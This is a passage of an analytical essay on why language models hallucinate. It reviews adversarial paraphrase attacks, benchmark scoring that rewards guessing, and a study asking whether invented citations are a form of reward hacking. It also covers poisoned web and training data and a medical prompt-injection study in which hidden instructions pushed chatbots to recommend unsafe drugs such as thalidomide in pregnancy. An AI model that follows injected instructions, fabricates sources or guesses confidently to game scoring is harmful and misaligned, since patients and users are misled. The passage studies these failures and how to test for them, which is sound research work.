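The title of *LLM Lies* echoes a 2019 paper by Andrew Ilyas and others, which linked adversarial examples to the ordinary behaviour of image classifiers. Ilyas and colleagues altered images so that classifiers mislabelled them, then trained new classifiers on the altered images and those labels. The labels looked wrong to people, but the new classifiers did well on ordinary images, so the patterns that made the attacks work were also useful for normal classification. Yao's team ran no equivalent experiment on language models.

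The researchers come closest to linking attacks with ordinary hallucinations in a proposed defence, which uses entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Vicuna's entropy at the first word of its reply was usually low for unaltered questions and higher for attacked ones. When the model was made to refuse whenever entropy exceeded 1.6, it still answered every unaltered question, but refused 61.5 per cent of the altered questions and 46.1 per cent of the meaningless strings. Researchers also use a model's uncertainty to detect spontaneous hallucinations, so the two kinds may well have something in common. But the unaltered questions in this test were ones the model could answer. To see whether attacked questions resemble ordinary failures, the researchers would also have needed ordinary questions that the model got wrong.

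### Rewordings that keep the question the same

Garbled questions are a poor guide to what happens to ordinary users. *SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) classes the method of *LLM Lies* as a "gibberish" attack and looks instead for rewordings that a person might type. Under its rules, "Does melatonin prevent delirium after hip surgery?" and "Can melatonin stop patients becoming delirious after a hip operation?" should count as the same question. Each version must imply the other, the new one may not add or drop information, and the right answer must stay the same. One language model proposed rewordings, and another rejected those that broke the rules. The search kept the ones that made a chosen wrong answer most probable.

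Liang and colleagues used 347 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam-style test. All seven models they attacked gave the correct option the highest probability on every question. An attack succeeded if the model chose a wrong option and then gave an explanation that GPT-4.1 classed as a hallucination. The main measure was the share of questions with at least one success in 30 tries. In a comparison that used 218 questions per method, rewording raised this share from 63.5 to 81.2 per cent for Llama-3-8B, from 48.2 to 80.3 per cent for Llama-3-3B, and from 10.2 to 36.9 per cent for Qwen-2.5-7B. A token-swapping search of the same family as the one in *LLM Lies* did worse than leaving the questions unchanged, with success rates of 9.9, 6.3 and 0.6 per cent respectively. Liang and colleagues explain that the search starts by adding a nonsense string, which makes the chosen wrong answer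 much less likely, and never fully recovers that lost probability.

Llama-3-8B hallucinated at least once in 30 tries on nearly two-thirds of the unaltered questions for which it gave the right answer the highest probability. It picks tokens partly at random, so an unlikely wrong answer has many chances to appear over 30 tries.

Liang and colleagues report no errors of meaning in their rewordings, but this is weak evidence because they measured those errors with the same model that had filtered the rewordings. When two people reviewed a sample, one judged 77 per cent of the rewordings that the model had passed to be equivalent to the originals, and the other 68 per cent. Some of the successes may therefore be answers to a different question. The successful rewordings also tended to be longer and more varied in vocabulary than the originals, and the researchers suggest that such wording obscures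 the point of a question. But they had told the model that proposed the rewordings to write in styles such as "sophisticated" and "linguistically rich", so the search had mostly elaborate wordings to choose from.

Atri Vivek Sharma, Brian Formento and Alessio Lomuscio extended this approach to models that answer from a supplied text. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, they changed only the question and had another model judge whether the answer was faithful to the text. They tested five open and five commercial models on company filings, passages on general topics, and passages written to contradict common knowledge. They turned off random sampling, so any change in the answer came from the change in the question.

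The table gives the percentage of questions that the commercial models answered faithfully, before and after the questions were reworded with a version of Liang and colleagues' method that uses only a model's replies.

| Model | Company filings | General topics | Deliberately false passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 100 → 84 | 100 → 86 | 86 → 48 |
| GPT-5-nano | 98 → 72 | 100 → 78 | 84 → 42 |
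| GPT-5-mini | 94 → 72 | 100 → 76 | 72 → 22 |
| GPT-5-chat | 96 → 82 | 100 → 90 | 92 → 38 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 98 → 46 | 100 → 60 | 82 → 36 |

Sharma and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini's faithfulness fell by "up to 50%". The drop was 50 percentage points, from 72 to 22 per cent, so about 70 per cent of the previously faithful answers became unfaithful. Two other models lost slightly more on one of the datasets. Among the open models, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 98 to 78 per cent on general topics and from 53 to 22 per cent on the false passages. Larger Llama models were generally more accurate on the original questions but not consistently harder to attack.

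The study also casts doubt on attacks that swap single tokens. When Sharma and colleagues ran such an attack on the small model Gemma3-1B with loose limits on the swaps, its apparent success rate was above 90 per cent. The rate fell below 15 per cent after a judge excluded questions whose meaning had changed. With the tightest limit, the same exclusion cut the rate from 80 to 20 per cent. Yao and colleagues limited only the number of changed tokens, so much of their success may also have come from changing what the questions meant.

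### What counted as a success

An answer can be unfaithful to the supplied text and still be true. For four of the five commercial models, faithfulness fell most on the deliberately false passages. One of these passages, about a contagious cancer of Tasmanian devils, contains the false conclusion that the disease is best classed as non-infectious. MiniMax-M2.1 repeated this conclusion when given the original question. When the question was reworded, it correctly called the disease a transmissible cancer. Sharma and colleagues list this among their successful attacks, and the new answer is a source-contradicting hallucination by the standard of the supplied text, even though it is true and the original answer was false.

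Other successes were refusals. The researchers had a model check each failure for five kinds of fault, and a failure could receive several labels. "Abstention" covered refusing, hedging or claiming to lack information, and "grounding" covered unsupported or invented content.

| Attack method | Access to the model | Abstention | Unsupported content | Faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN (synonym swaps) | Internal | 45.5% | 9.1% | 27.3% |
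| SECA | Token probabilities | 56.4% | 5.9% | 17.6% |
| SECA | Replies only | 22.7% | 10.7% | 28.7% |
| PAIR (rewording with feedback) | Replies only | 23.4% | 19.6% | 35.5% |

Abstentions are common in the first two rows partly because those methods searched for wordings that made the reply "Unable to answer" more probable. The researchers chose that reply because it could serve as a target for every question. The AutoDAN row is also based on very few cases. Its figures are all multiples of one-eleventh, so the 45.5 and 9.1 per cent probably represent five replies and one reply out of eleven.

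When a model replies that it can't find an answer in a text that contains it, it has failed its user, and an attacker might want that. But such a reply invents nothing, and a clinician who gets one will probably look elsewhere. If the 10.7 per cent in the third row applied equally to every model and dataset, only about five of the 50 points that GPT-5-mini lost would involve unsupported content. More of them would be hallucinations in the wider sense, because a misreading or a bad inference can also produce a false statement. The five percentages for that method add up to about 81, so at least about 19 per cent of its successes had no label.

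### The worst wording and the usual one

All these attacks look for the worst case. Let h(w) be the probability that a model hallucinates when asked a question in wording w, and let P(w) be the share of users who use that wording. The average-case rate is the sum of P(w) · h(w) over all wordings, and the worst-case rate is the largest h(w). Suppose a question has 1,000 equally common wordings, of which 999 produce a hallucination 1 per cent of the time and one does so 90 per cent of the time. The worst-case rate is then 90 per cent, while the average-case rate is 1.09 per cent.

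The 90 per cent figure matters to an attacker who can choose the wording. A hospital whose staff type their own questions will mostly see the 1.09 per cent figure. But it would see the 90 per cent figure without any attack if its software turned every question into a standard form that happened to use the bad wording.

Liang and colleagues add a second worst case by counting a question as a success if any of 30 tries works. Their fuller results also give single-try rates. For the questions on clinical knowledge, these were:

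| Model | Original, one try | Reworded, one try | Original, any of 30 | Reworded, any of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 7% | 28% | 64% | 79% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 1% | 16% | 15% | 36% |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 2% | 32% | 5% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 0% | 21% | 4% | 40% |

Allowing 30 tries makes the models look much less reliable, but it can also hide the effect of rewording. For Llama-3-8B, rewording quadruples the single-try hallucination rate, from 7 to 28 per cent, but raises the 30-try rate by less than a quarter. Some of the original questions are also much more likely than others to produce hallucinations. If each had the same 7 per cent chance on each try, nearly 90 per cent of them would produce at least one hallucination in 30 tries, but only 64 per cent did.

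Most people ask a question once, so the single-try figures are closer to ordinary use. But the 28 per cent is still a worst case, because the wording came from a search. To estimate the risk to ordinary users, researchers would have to ask each question in many equivalent wordings, preferably from real users and chosen without regard to the answers, and average the results. The two studies' main results don't provide that average, because they compare original questions with wordings chosen to cause hallucinations.

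Sharma and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on faithfulness. Ordinary users would probably see higher faithfulness than these attacks produced, but a better search method might reduce it further. On the false passages, for example, one method reduced GPT-5-mini's faithfulness to 48 per cent and another to 22 per cent. Both teams leave reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, to future research, so these percentages may not apply to the strongest current systems.

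### A paraphrase with no adversary

If a clinician happens to type the same wording that an adversarial search would have picked, the question is an adversarial example by the mathematical definition, even though nobody has attacked the model. *The Illusionist's Prompt* (2025) builds its "hallucination attack" from linguistic nuance and describes its queries as maliciously crafted, but someone with no bad intent could write the same sentence.

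If harmless paraphrases can cause hallucinations, then training has left the model oversensitive to wording, which affects even people who are not trying to exploit it. That is an intrinsic failure, so the attack studies support part of the intrinsic view, even though they use the language of attacks. Their support doesn't extend to facts the model never learned, because they mostly used questions the models could already answer.

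Researchers could run the same search in reverse to help sort spontaneous hallucinations by cause. They would start with a wrong answer to an ordinary question and look for equivalent wordings that produced the right one. If many did, the model would have the fact and the original wording would have caused the error, much as in an adversarial example. If the right answer appeared no more often than by chance, the model would probably lack the fact, as should be the case for Kalai's birthday. Researchers would have to choose the rewordings without using the right answer, because otherwise the search could put that answer into the question, as happened with "Barry".

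Even then, similar outputs could come from different processes inside the model. To look for a common mechanism, researchers could collect right and wrong answers to both ordinary and reworded questions, all on similar subjects and of similar length. They would need the right answers to reworded questions to separate the effects of error from the effects of unusual wording. They could then train a detector on the model's internal activity to recognize errors on ordinary questions, and test it on reworded ones. Success would suggest a common mechanism, but the detector might only be picking up uncertainty that accompanies both kinds of error. Researchers could get better evidence by intervening in the model. If suppressing some component reduced spontaneous fabrications, they could check whether it also reduced the induced ones, without making the model refuse more questions or give fewer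 correct answers.

Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks until it resists them, would be another test. Yao and colleagues leave it to future work because it takes a lot of computation for large models. If spontaneous and induced fabrications have the same cause, a model trained to resist rewordings should also invent fewer birthdays and dissertations in answer to plain questions. If the causes differ, the training would make its answers more consistent but no more accurate about facts it never learned, and it would still have to learn to abstain when asked about those.

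## The view that training rewards guessing

In the second half of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues argue that training usually doesn't reward a model for saying "I don't know." Developers tune models to do well on tests that give no credit for admitting ignorance, so the models learn to guess. If they are right, fabrication still doesn't require an attacker, but it is partly a habit that developers have trained into their models and could remove.

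### Why guessing pays

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. If a model has probability p of being right, a guess earns p points on average and an abstention earns zero. Even a random guess at Kalai's birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that abstention is never the best choice under this scoring, whatever the test-taker believes about the answers. They imagine two models with the same knowledge. One signals uncertainty and never hallucinates, while the other always guesses and gets the higher score.

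They looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". On the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies from 1 to 10, but the grading instructions suggest that saying "I don't know" could score below a "fair" reply that contains hallucinations. Language models also help mark three of the other nine, and may occasionally mark a wrong guess as correct.

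Kalai and colleagues doubt that extra hallucination tests will solve the problem, because a model that stops guessing loses points on nearly every other benchmark. By contrast, a developer whose model opens too many replies with "Certainly" can fix that with a single test, because dropping the word doesn't lower the model's scores on other benchmarks.

They would instead write a penalty into the existing benchmarks. Each question would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A right answer would still earn one point and "I don't know" would earn zero. The average score from answering is then

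p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is above t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. A model that is 80 per cent sure gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, and a model that is 70 per cent sure loses 0.2. (The paper gives this penalty as 2, but that must be a slip, because a penalty of 2 makes answering worthwhile at any confidence above two-thirds.) At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9, and at t = 0 it disappears, which is ordinary marking.

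Some school exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have deducted marks for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want each question to state its confidence threshold, so that a single model can do best on all of them by answering when its confidence is high enough and abstaining otherwise. If the threshold is hidden, a model has to use the same level of caution throughout, and will answer too often on some tests and too rarely on others. They think the penalty should ideally match the harm a wrong answer does, but consider this impractical because the harm depends on the question, the application and its users.

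The weak point is the link from benchmarks to training. A benchmark tests a finished model, so it affects later models only if developers use its scores to choose between training methods, or use the same kind of marking as a reward during training. Both are plausible, but Kalai and colleagues ran no training experiment to measure the effect. Mohsin and colleagues also list right-or-wrong marking among their four sources of hallucination, and conclude that the four together make hallucination intrinsic to language models. That conclusion doesn't follow for marking, because people chose the scheme and can change it.

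### Asking for citations

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) looked for this habit in invented citations. Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse at the goal itself. Here the goal is an answer with real sources, and the stand-in is an answer that looks sourced. A rater who doesn't check references will like the invented Penhallow trial as much as a real one. Kalai and colleagues are mainly concerned with exam-style marking rather than raters' preferences, but both reward a model more for a confident invention than for admitting it doesn't know.

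Naboulsi registered the predictions and methods before collecting any answers. The 900 questions covered US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. In each field, 100 questions were about well-known works, 100 were about real but obscure works with 2 to 49 citations, and 100 had no correct citation because the work did not exist.

Twelve open models answered the questions. Three were base models with 8, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and the other nine were successive post-trained versions, three for each base model. The first version followed supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), the second followed preference training, and the third was the final release, which in two of the three families came after reinforcement learning. Comparing versions of the same base model keeps its original knowledge roughly constant. Each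 model answered every question under four prompts, producing 43,200 replies. A reply counted as a fabrication if at least one of its citations was invented, and as clean if it cited nothing.

For obscure works, the estimated share of replies with a fabrication rose from 4.8 per cent in the base models to 56.7 per cent in the final versions. These figures apply only to obscure works, though the abstract gives them as a rise "across the board". The share also rose steeply for the other two groups. Most of the increase came with supervised fine-tuning. The odds of a fabrication were 10 times the base model's after that stage, and 17 times after each of the next two. The reward-hacking explanation does not easily account for this, because during supervised fine-tuning a model imitates examples and does not yet receive rewards.

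Part of the increase reflects how rarely base models cite anything. The 13-billion-parameter base model included a citation in 5.3 per cent of its replies, compared with 76.3 per cent for its final version. A reply without citations can't contain an invented one, so Naboulsi warns against reading the base models' low rates of invented citations as a sign of care.

Changing only the prompt produced the clearest result. The table compares the estimated share of replies with a fabrication when the models received the plain question with the share when the prompt also asked for at least two citations.

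| Models | Plain question | Citations requested | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| Post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |

The two changes differ by 47.8 points overall and by more than 40 points in each of the three fields. A model has the same knowledge under both prompts, so missing knowledge cannot by itself explain why the post-trained models invented so much more when asked for sources.

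Asking for citations might also increase fabrication just by making replies longer, which leaves more room for mistakes. To test this, Naboulsi used a third prompt that asked for a thorough answer of several paragraphs and did not mention sources. The post-trained models fabricated in about 45 per cent of those replies, 28 percentage points less than when the prompt asked for citations, so length explains only part of the effect. The number of citations explains another part, because each extra citation is another chance to fabricate. Replies contained 1.48 citations on average when the prompt requested them and 0.97 when it requested only length.

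The fourth prompt told the models that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation. This instruction cut the share of replies that included a citation from 67.7 to 31.9 per cent, although Naboulsi reports that the models hardly ever abstained outright.

### The prediction that failed

Naboulsi predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most for obscure works, where models should be most prone to invent, but did not find this. The first analysis covered only 12 of the 23 models in the registered plan and had a 73 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. Naboulsi then added three models, which raised that chance to 83 per cent, and the estimated effect was slightly negative.

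The main prompt result held in the larger group, with a difference of 41.5 points. But one of the new models, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, fabricated in 71.7 per cent of its replies when asked for citations, up from 47.8 per cent. The other three base models had fabricated less when asked. Naboulsi cannot explain the exception, so the study no longer supports a general claim that base models invent less when asked for sources.

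The failed prediction may be weaker evidence against reward hacking than Naboulsi suggests. Raters who don't check citations would reward an invented one as readily on a famous subject as on an obscure one, which should make models invent citations on all kinds of subjects. But greater obedience alone should also produce a general increase in invented citations.

Naboulsi tested whether a careless rater would encourage the habit by training a simple preference model on surface features of citations, such as their number and format, but not on whether the cited works existed. The model favoured the post-trained reply over the base reply in 86 per cent of pairs. When both replies had the same number of citations, this fell to 52 per cent, close to chance, so the preference was almost entirely for more citations. However, half the training data were base replies and half were post-trained replies,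 so the model may have learned to recognize post-trained text by its citations. The result therefore does not show that the people who rate chatbots prefer such text.

The measurements are also rough. A language model with web search decided whether many of the citations were real. In a check of 150 citations, it caught 78 per cent of the fabrications, and about a fifth of the citations it called fabricated were real. It also became stricter partway through the study, though Naboulsi found no sign that this affected some training stages more than others. Naboulsi alone did all the human labelling. Without a late correction to the checking, the 47.8-point difference falls to 33.5 points. The direction of the result is therefore much more certain than its size. The study tested only open models with at most 72 billion parameters, so it provides no evidence about the leading commercial systems.

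Naboulsi's own answer to the question in the title is "possibly, but not proven".

### Separating the explanations

At least three explanations fit some of this evidence.

| Explanation | Why a model invents a source | Evidence for it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | It has no real source to give | The statistical bound on facts absent from training | The same model invents far more when asked for sources |
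| Rewarded guessing | Training favoured answers that look complete | Benchmark marking; the preference model | Most of the increase came before any reward |
| Instruction-following | It obeys a request it cannot properly meet | The effect of the citation prompt | Post-trained models also invented citations in 34% of replies to the plain question |

The last difficulty is mild, because a question about a particular paper or case can itself prompt a citation. The explanations are also compatible, since a gap in a model's knowledge may make fabrication possible, while post-training determines whether the model guesses or responds that it doesn't know.

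Naboulsi points out that only an experiment that changes the reward during training could show that the reward causes fabrication. Researchers could give different rewards to copies of one fine-tuned model. One copy would earn points for every citation, real or not, and another only for following instructions unrelated to sources. They would train both until they followed instructions equally well, then test them on new questions with and without a request for citations. If the first copy invented many more sources, the citation reward would be responsible. If both invented about the same number, and more than the original model, instruction-following would be the better explanation.

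The researchers could measure the role of missing knowledge by teaching the obscure papers to two more copies of the model before applying the same two rewards. They would also need to vary the example answers in supervised fine-tuning, since most of the increase appeared there. Training on confident answers about facts the model never learned might teach it to make things up. Kalai and colleagues cite an experiment by Zorik Gekhman and others in which fine-tuning on new information first lowered hallucination rates and later raised them.

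Developers could test whether training can remove the fault by rewarding a copy of the model for real citations and penalizing it for invented ones. The test would not show what caused the fault, because a penalty could suppress fabrication whatever its cause.

Some evidence suggests that a model has the information it would need to recognize an invented citation. Naboulsi trained a detector on the internal activity of the final 8-billion-parameter model, and it ranked an invented citation as more suspect than a real one 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. A detector trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance on citations, so developers might have to teach models to recognize invented citations specifically.

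### How often the strongest models guess

Declan Jackson and three colleagues at the testing company Artificial Analysis built *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark that scores abstention. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so abstaining doesn't lower the score. This matches the 1-point penalty for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues pair with a confidence threshold of 50 per cent.

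The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as the share of wrong answers among all replies that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. A model that answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on the other 10 therefore has a rate of 100 per cent, while one that abstains on every question has a rate of zero. In September 2026 the lowest rate, 1 per cent, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model with limited knowledge.

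In version 1.1, released in October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11 per cent. It must therefore have answered about 59 per cent of the questions correctly and 5 per cent wrongly, and abstained or given a partial answer on the rest. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model, with 68 per cent right and a net score of 46, so it must have been wrong on about 22 per cent of the questions, or roughly 69 per cent of those it did not get right.

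Which of the two models is better depends on how serious an error is. The next table gives their scores per 100 questions under different penalties for errors. It assumes that neither model would change its answers if told the penalty, though a model that follows instructions well might abstain more.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
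|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 68 | 59 |
| 1 | 50% | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 75% | 2 | 45 |
| 9 | 90% | −130 | 18 |

Fable 5.1 is clearly ahead when answers are marked only right or wrong. With a penalty of 3 for wrong answers, which seems modest for a question about treatment, it scores barely better than a model that always abstains.

Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate in version 1.1, at 4 per cent. But its net score was not among the top three, so it answered at most about 48 per cent of the questions correctly. Its low rate came with less knowledge, more abstention or both.

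Developers publish their own test results in the system cards that accompany new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, from the first half of 2026, reported three tests of factual knowledge, all run without web search. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online guide to the card, the model answered 60.1 per cent of one set of difficult questions correctly and said it was unsure on 12.9 per cent, which leaves 27 per cent wrong. When it did not give the right answer, it guessed about twice as often as it said it was unsure, much like Fable 5.1.

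All these questions are deliberately hard, so the results measure how a model behaves at the limits of its knowledge, and the leading models differ greatly in this. The results don't show how often a model would invent a study when answering a hospital's 10,000 monthly questions, partly because a wrong answer on these tests may be a real person's name or a real date that doesn't fit the question.

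### Whether rates fell when the scoring changed

The best net scores have risen quickly since *AA-Omniscience* appeared in November 2025. Only three of the first models scored above zero, led by Claude 4.1 Opus at 4.8. Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon reached 13, mainly because it answered more questions correctly, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The top score was 33 in April 2026 and 44 in September, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led. Version 1.1 removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so Gemini 4 Carbon's 54 probably understates the progress.

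A higher net score can come from more knowledge or from less guessing, and the hallucination rate helps to distinguish the two. At the launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported the lowest rate, 28 per cent, for Claude 4.5 Haiku, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had rates above 84 per cent. Google's rate has since fallen to 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon. OpenAI's rate had not improved by April 2026, when GPT-5.5 got 57 per cent right with a net score of 20, which implies a rate of 86 per cent. By September, GPT-6 Astra's scores implied a rate of no more than about 60 per cent.

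Anthropic seems to have moved the other way. Its models had the three lowest rates at the launch, but the rate for Fable 5.1 is about 69 per cent. Newer models are also not always more cautious within a single year. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reported in August 2026 that Claude Opus 5 was more prone to hallucination than the earlier Fable 5.

These differences suggest that developers have a good deal of control over guessing. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 59 per cent of the questions correctly and only 5 per cent wrongly, so broad knowledge doesn't make a high rate unavoidable. But the differences don't show that the new scoring caused the improvement. Google may have changed its training for other reasons, the questions changed in October, and the set of questions that a model can't answer changes as it learns more. A fair test would compare two versions of one model that differ only in how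 training scored abstention.

Kalai and colleagues mainly propose penalizing errors in the mainstream benchmarks, which would be a larger change than adding one more hallucination test. Artificial Analysis has taken a step in this direction with a benchmark of legal work developed with the company Harvey. Since version 1.1 of that benchmark, work in which the judges find a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. But a hallucination is penalized no more than an ordinary failure, so a model that has no better answer still gains nothing by abstaining.

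### What web search changes

An assistant with search should do better than these tests of recall suggest, because search can supply facts the model never learned. But search doesn't remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues note that their result about right-or-wrong marking also applies to models with search, because guessing still scores better than abstaining whenever the search finds nothing convincing.

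There is much less evidence on systems with search, and it is older. Naboulsi cites a study by Varun Magesh and others, first posted in May 2024, which found that commercial legal research tools hallucinated between 17 and 33 per cent of the time even though they retrieved documents before answering. That range covers all hallucinations, so the share of invented cases may have been lower, and the tools are more than two years older than current models. The range is not comparable with Gemini 4 Carbon's 11 per cent, which has a different denominator and comes from different questions.

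Search can also make errors harder for a reader to notice. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* warns that retrieved sources may improve a system's apparent reliability more than its actual reliability, because a citation is easier to display than to verify. A clinician who sees a link beside the Penhallow trial may be less likely to look it up. A hospital would therefore need to test its chatbot with search on, using its own staff's questions, and check that each cited study exists and supports the claim beside it.

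## The view that attackers make use of a built-in weakness

Many security researchers agree that models hallucinate without an attacker. They treat this tendency as a built-in weakness that becomes a security problem when someone can cause particular errors or collect the ones that models make anyway. Joseph Spracklen's team studies software packages that models invent. In an article for USENIX, an association of computing researchers, the team argues that such an error may seem harmless but gives attackers a new way in. Chen and colleagues also treat hallucination as a security risk in their survey.

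This view requires only that someone can exploit a model's faults, whereas the argument of *LLM Lies* requires spontaneous and induced fabrications to have the same cause. Researchers have studied four main ways to exploit these faults, which need very different kinds of access.

| Route | Who acts | What they control | What the model contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detail in a question | Anyone who writes or edits the question, perhaps by mistake | One term in the prompt | It treats the term as real and adds to it |
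| Planted source | Anyone who can publish online | Text that developers may train on or a chatbot may retrieve | It repeats the claim as fact |
| Prompt injection | Someone who can alter what the model reads | Instructions placed beside the user's words | It follows them |
| Harvested errors | Anyone who can query the model and register a name | What users find when they act on a fabrication | The fabrication itself |

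### A false detail in the question

In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) tested the first route with 300 simulated patient cases that physicians had checked. Each case contained one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition. They gave the cases to six models and counted a hallucination whenever a model elaborated on the invented item.

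The models did so in 66 per cent of cases on average. A prompt designed to reduce hallucinations lowered the average to 44 per cent. The rate for GPT-4o, the best of the six, fell from 53 to 23 per cent. (The researchers give a range of 50 to 82 per cent "across models and prompting methods", but that range can't include results from this prompt, because GPT-4o's rate with it was 23 per cent.) Turning off random sampling made no significant difference, so chance alone doesn't explain the errors. When a case mentions a test, the most probable continuation usually treats the test as real.

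The published title calls these false details "adversarial hallucination attacks". Mount Sinai, the health system where several of the researchers work, gives the paper a different title in its press release, *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, one that refers to "widespread hallucinations" and doesn't mention attacks. The experiment fits both descriptions, because a clinician could enter the same kind of false detail by mistake.

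The study has no baseline, because every reply came from a vignette with a false detail in it. Six models answering 300 vignettes under three conditions produce 5,400 replies, the total that Omar and colleagues report, which leaves no replies to unaltered vignettes. This hardly matters for the invented detail itself, since a model is very unlikely to bring up the same nonexistent blood test unprompted, so nearly all of the 66 per cent must be induced. But the study doesn't measure how often these models invent some other finding when no false detail has been added to the case.

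It also can't show why the warning helped. The models may have become better at recognizing invented terms, or they may have become more likely to reject anything unfamiliar. Researchers could find out by adding vignettes that mention real but rare tests. If the warning made a model reject those too, some of the improvement would come from a general caution that also makes its advice worse.

The software vendor Respan describes a 2026 follow-up in which GPT-5 elaborated on the false detail in 65 per cent of cases, against 53 per cent for GPT-4o. If this second-hand figure is right, a more capable model did worse on the same test. That would be unsurprising if the fault is that models accept what the user says, since more medical knowledge doesn't by itself make a model challenge the question.

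### Planted sources

Bixonimania, the eye condition that Osmanovic Thunström invented, reached chatbots by the second route. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, in April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to too much exposure to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might match it.

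The dates suggest that her team's blog posts contributed more to these answers than the two fake preprints did. The first post went up in mid-March 2024. The first preprint appeared on 26 April, which left chatbots only a few days of that month to pick it up. The second, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), which lists invented author names, appeared on 6 May.

Chatbots may have given some of the answers without drawing on a planted source, because the questions named bixonimania and the vignette experiment shows that models often elaborate on a condition nobody has published. Other questions described discoloured eyelids and blue light without naming the disease. Answers to those questions that named bixonimania are much better evidence of the planted source's influence, because a chatbot is very unlikely to produce that word by chance. As a control, the team could have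 asked about a second, equally plausible invented disease that it never put online. The experiment seems to have had no such control, and the team reported examples of answers instead of a rate.

Corrections took about two years. On 30 March 2026, the journal *Cureus* retracted the article that had cited one of the preprints, and *Nature* reported the story on 7 April. Three days later the preprint server withdrew the second paper for "fabricated and non-authentic content". Several chatbots then began to describe the disease as a hoax, so new text on the web seems to have corrected the error much as earlier text had introduced it.

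As with the planted Penhallow report, it is debatable whether a chatbot that faithfully repeats its sources has hallucinated. Alex Ruani, a misinformation researcher quoted by Smithsonian magazine, puts much of the blame on scientific systems that failed to filter out the papers. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease*, an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, instead attributes the harm to the chatbots' training data and how they generate responses.

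There are two reasons to doubt that the chatbots were faithful to their sources. First, any chatbot that retrieved a paper stating that it was made up, and then described the disease as real, hallucinated by contradicting its source. Second, the chatbots dropped the attribution. They could have said truthfully that a preprint describes a condition called bixonimania, but they presented an invented disease as fact.

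This matters for remedies, because a common way to reduce hallucinations is to make a model follow retrieved documents more closely. That should help with the Penhallow trial when nobody has tampered with the documents, but it would make a planted report of the trial more effective. A test that only checks answers against the retrieved text would record an improvement even then.

Planted text can also reach a model through training. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Alber and others at NYU Langone replaced one in every 100,000 training tokens with medical misinformation. Harmful completions rose by 4.8 per cent. The poisoned model did as well as a clean one on standard medical benchmarks, so ordinary testing would not have exposed it. The team proposed checking outputs against a knowledge graph, a database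 of established relationships between medical concepts.

The team also trained a clean model, so this experiment has the baseline that the bixonimania case lacks. But the 4.8 per cent increase is hard to interpret without the starting rate. If 10 per cent of the clean model's completions were harmful, a relative increase of 4.8 per cent would raise the figure to about 10.5 per cent, while an increase of 4.8 percentage points would raise it to 14.8 per cent. Though only 0.001 per cent of the training data, the poison would amount to 10 million tokens in a training set of a trillion, and an outsider would have to get all of that text past the developers' filters.

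### Hidden instructions in medical advice

The strongest effects come from prompt injection. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, ran 216 simulated conversations between a patient and a chatbot, half of them with an injection. They tested 12 clinical scenarios on three small commercial models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-flash-lite and Claude-3-haiku, and ran each combination three times with the injection and three times without. In the injected half, software added hidden instructions to the patient's third message. Some instructions promoted red ginseng or an opioid in terms that suited the patient's case. For the most dangerous recommendations, such as thalidomide for a pregnant woman with nausea, the instructions included fake meta-analyses or guidelines.

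An injection counted as successful if the chatbot made an unsafe recommendation at the next turn. The chatbot did so in 102 of 108 injected conversations (94.4 per cent) and in 4 of 108 controls (3.7 per cent). The injection therefore raised the rate of unsafe recommendations by about 91 percentage points.

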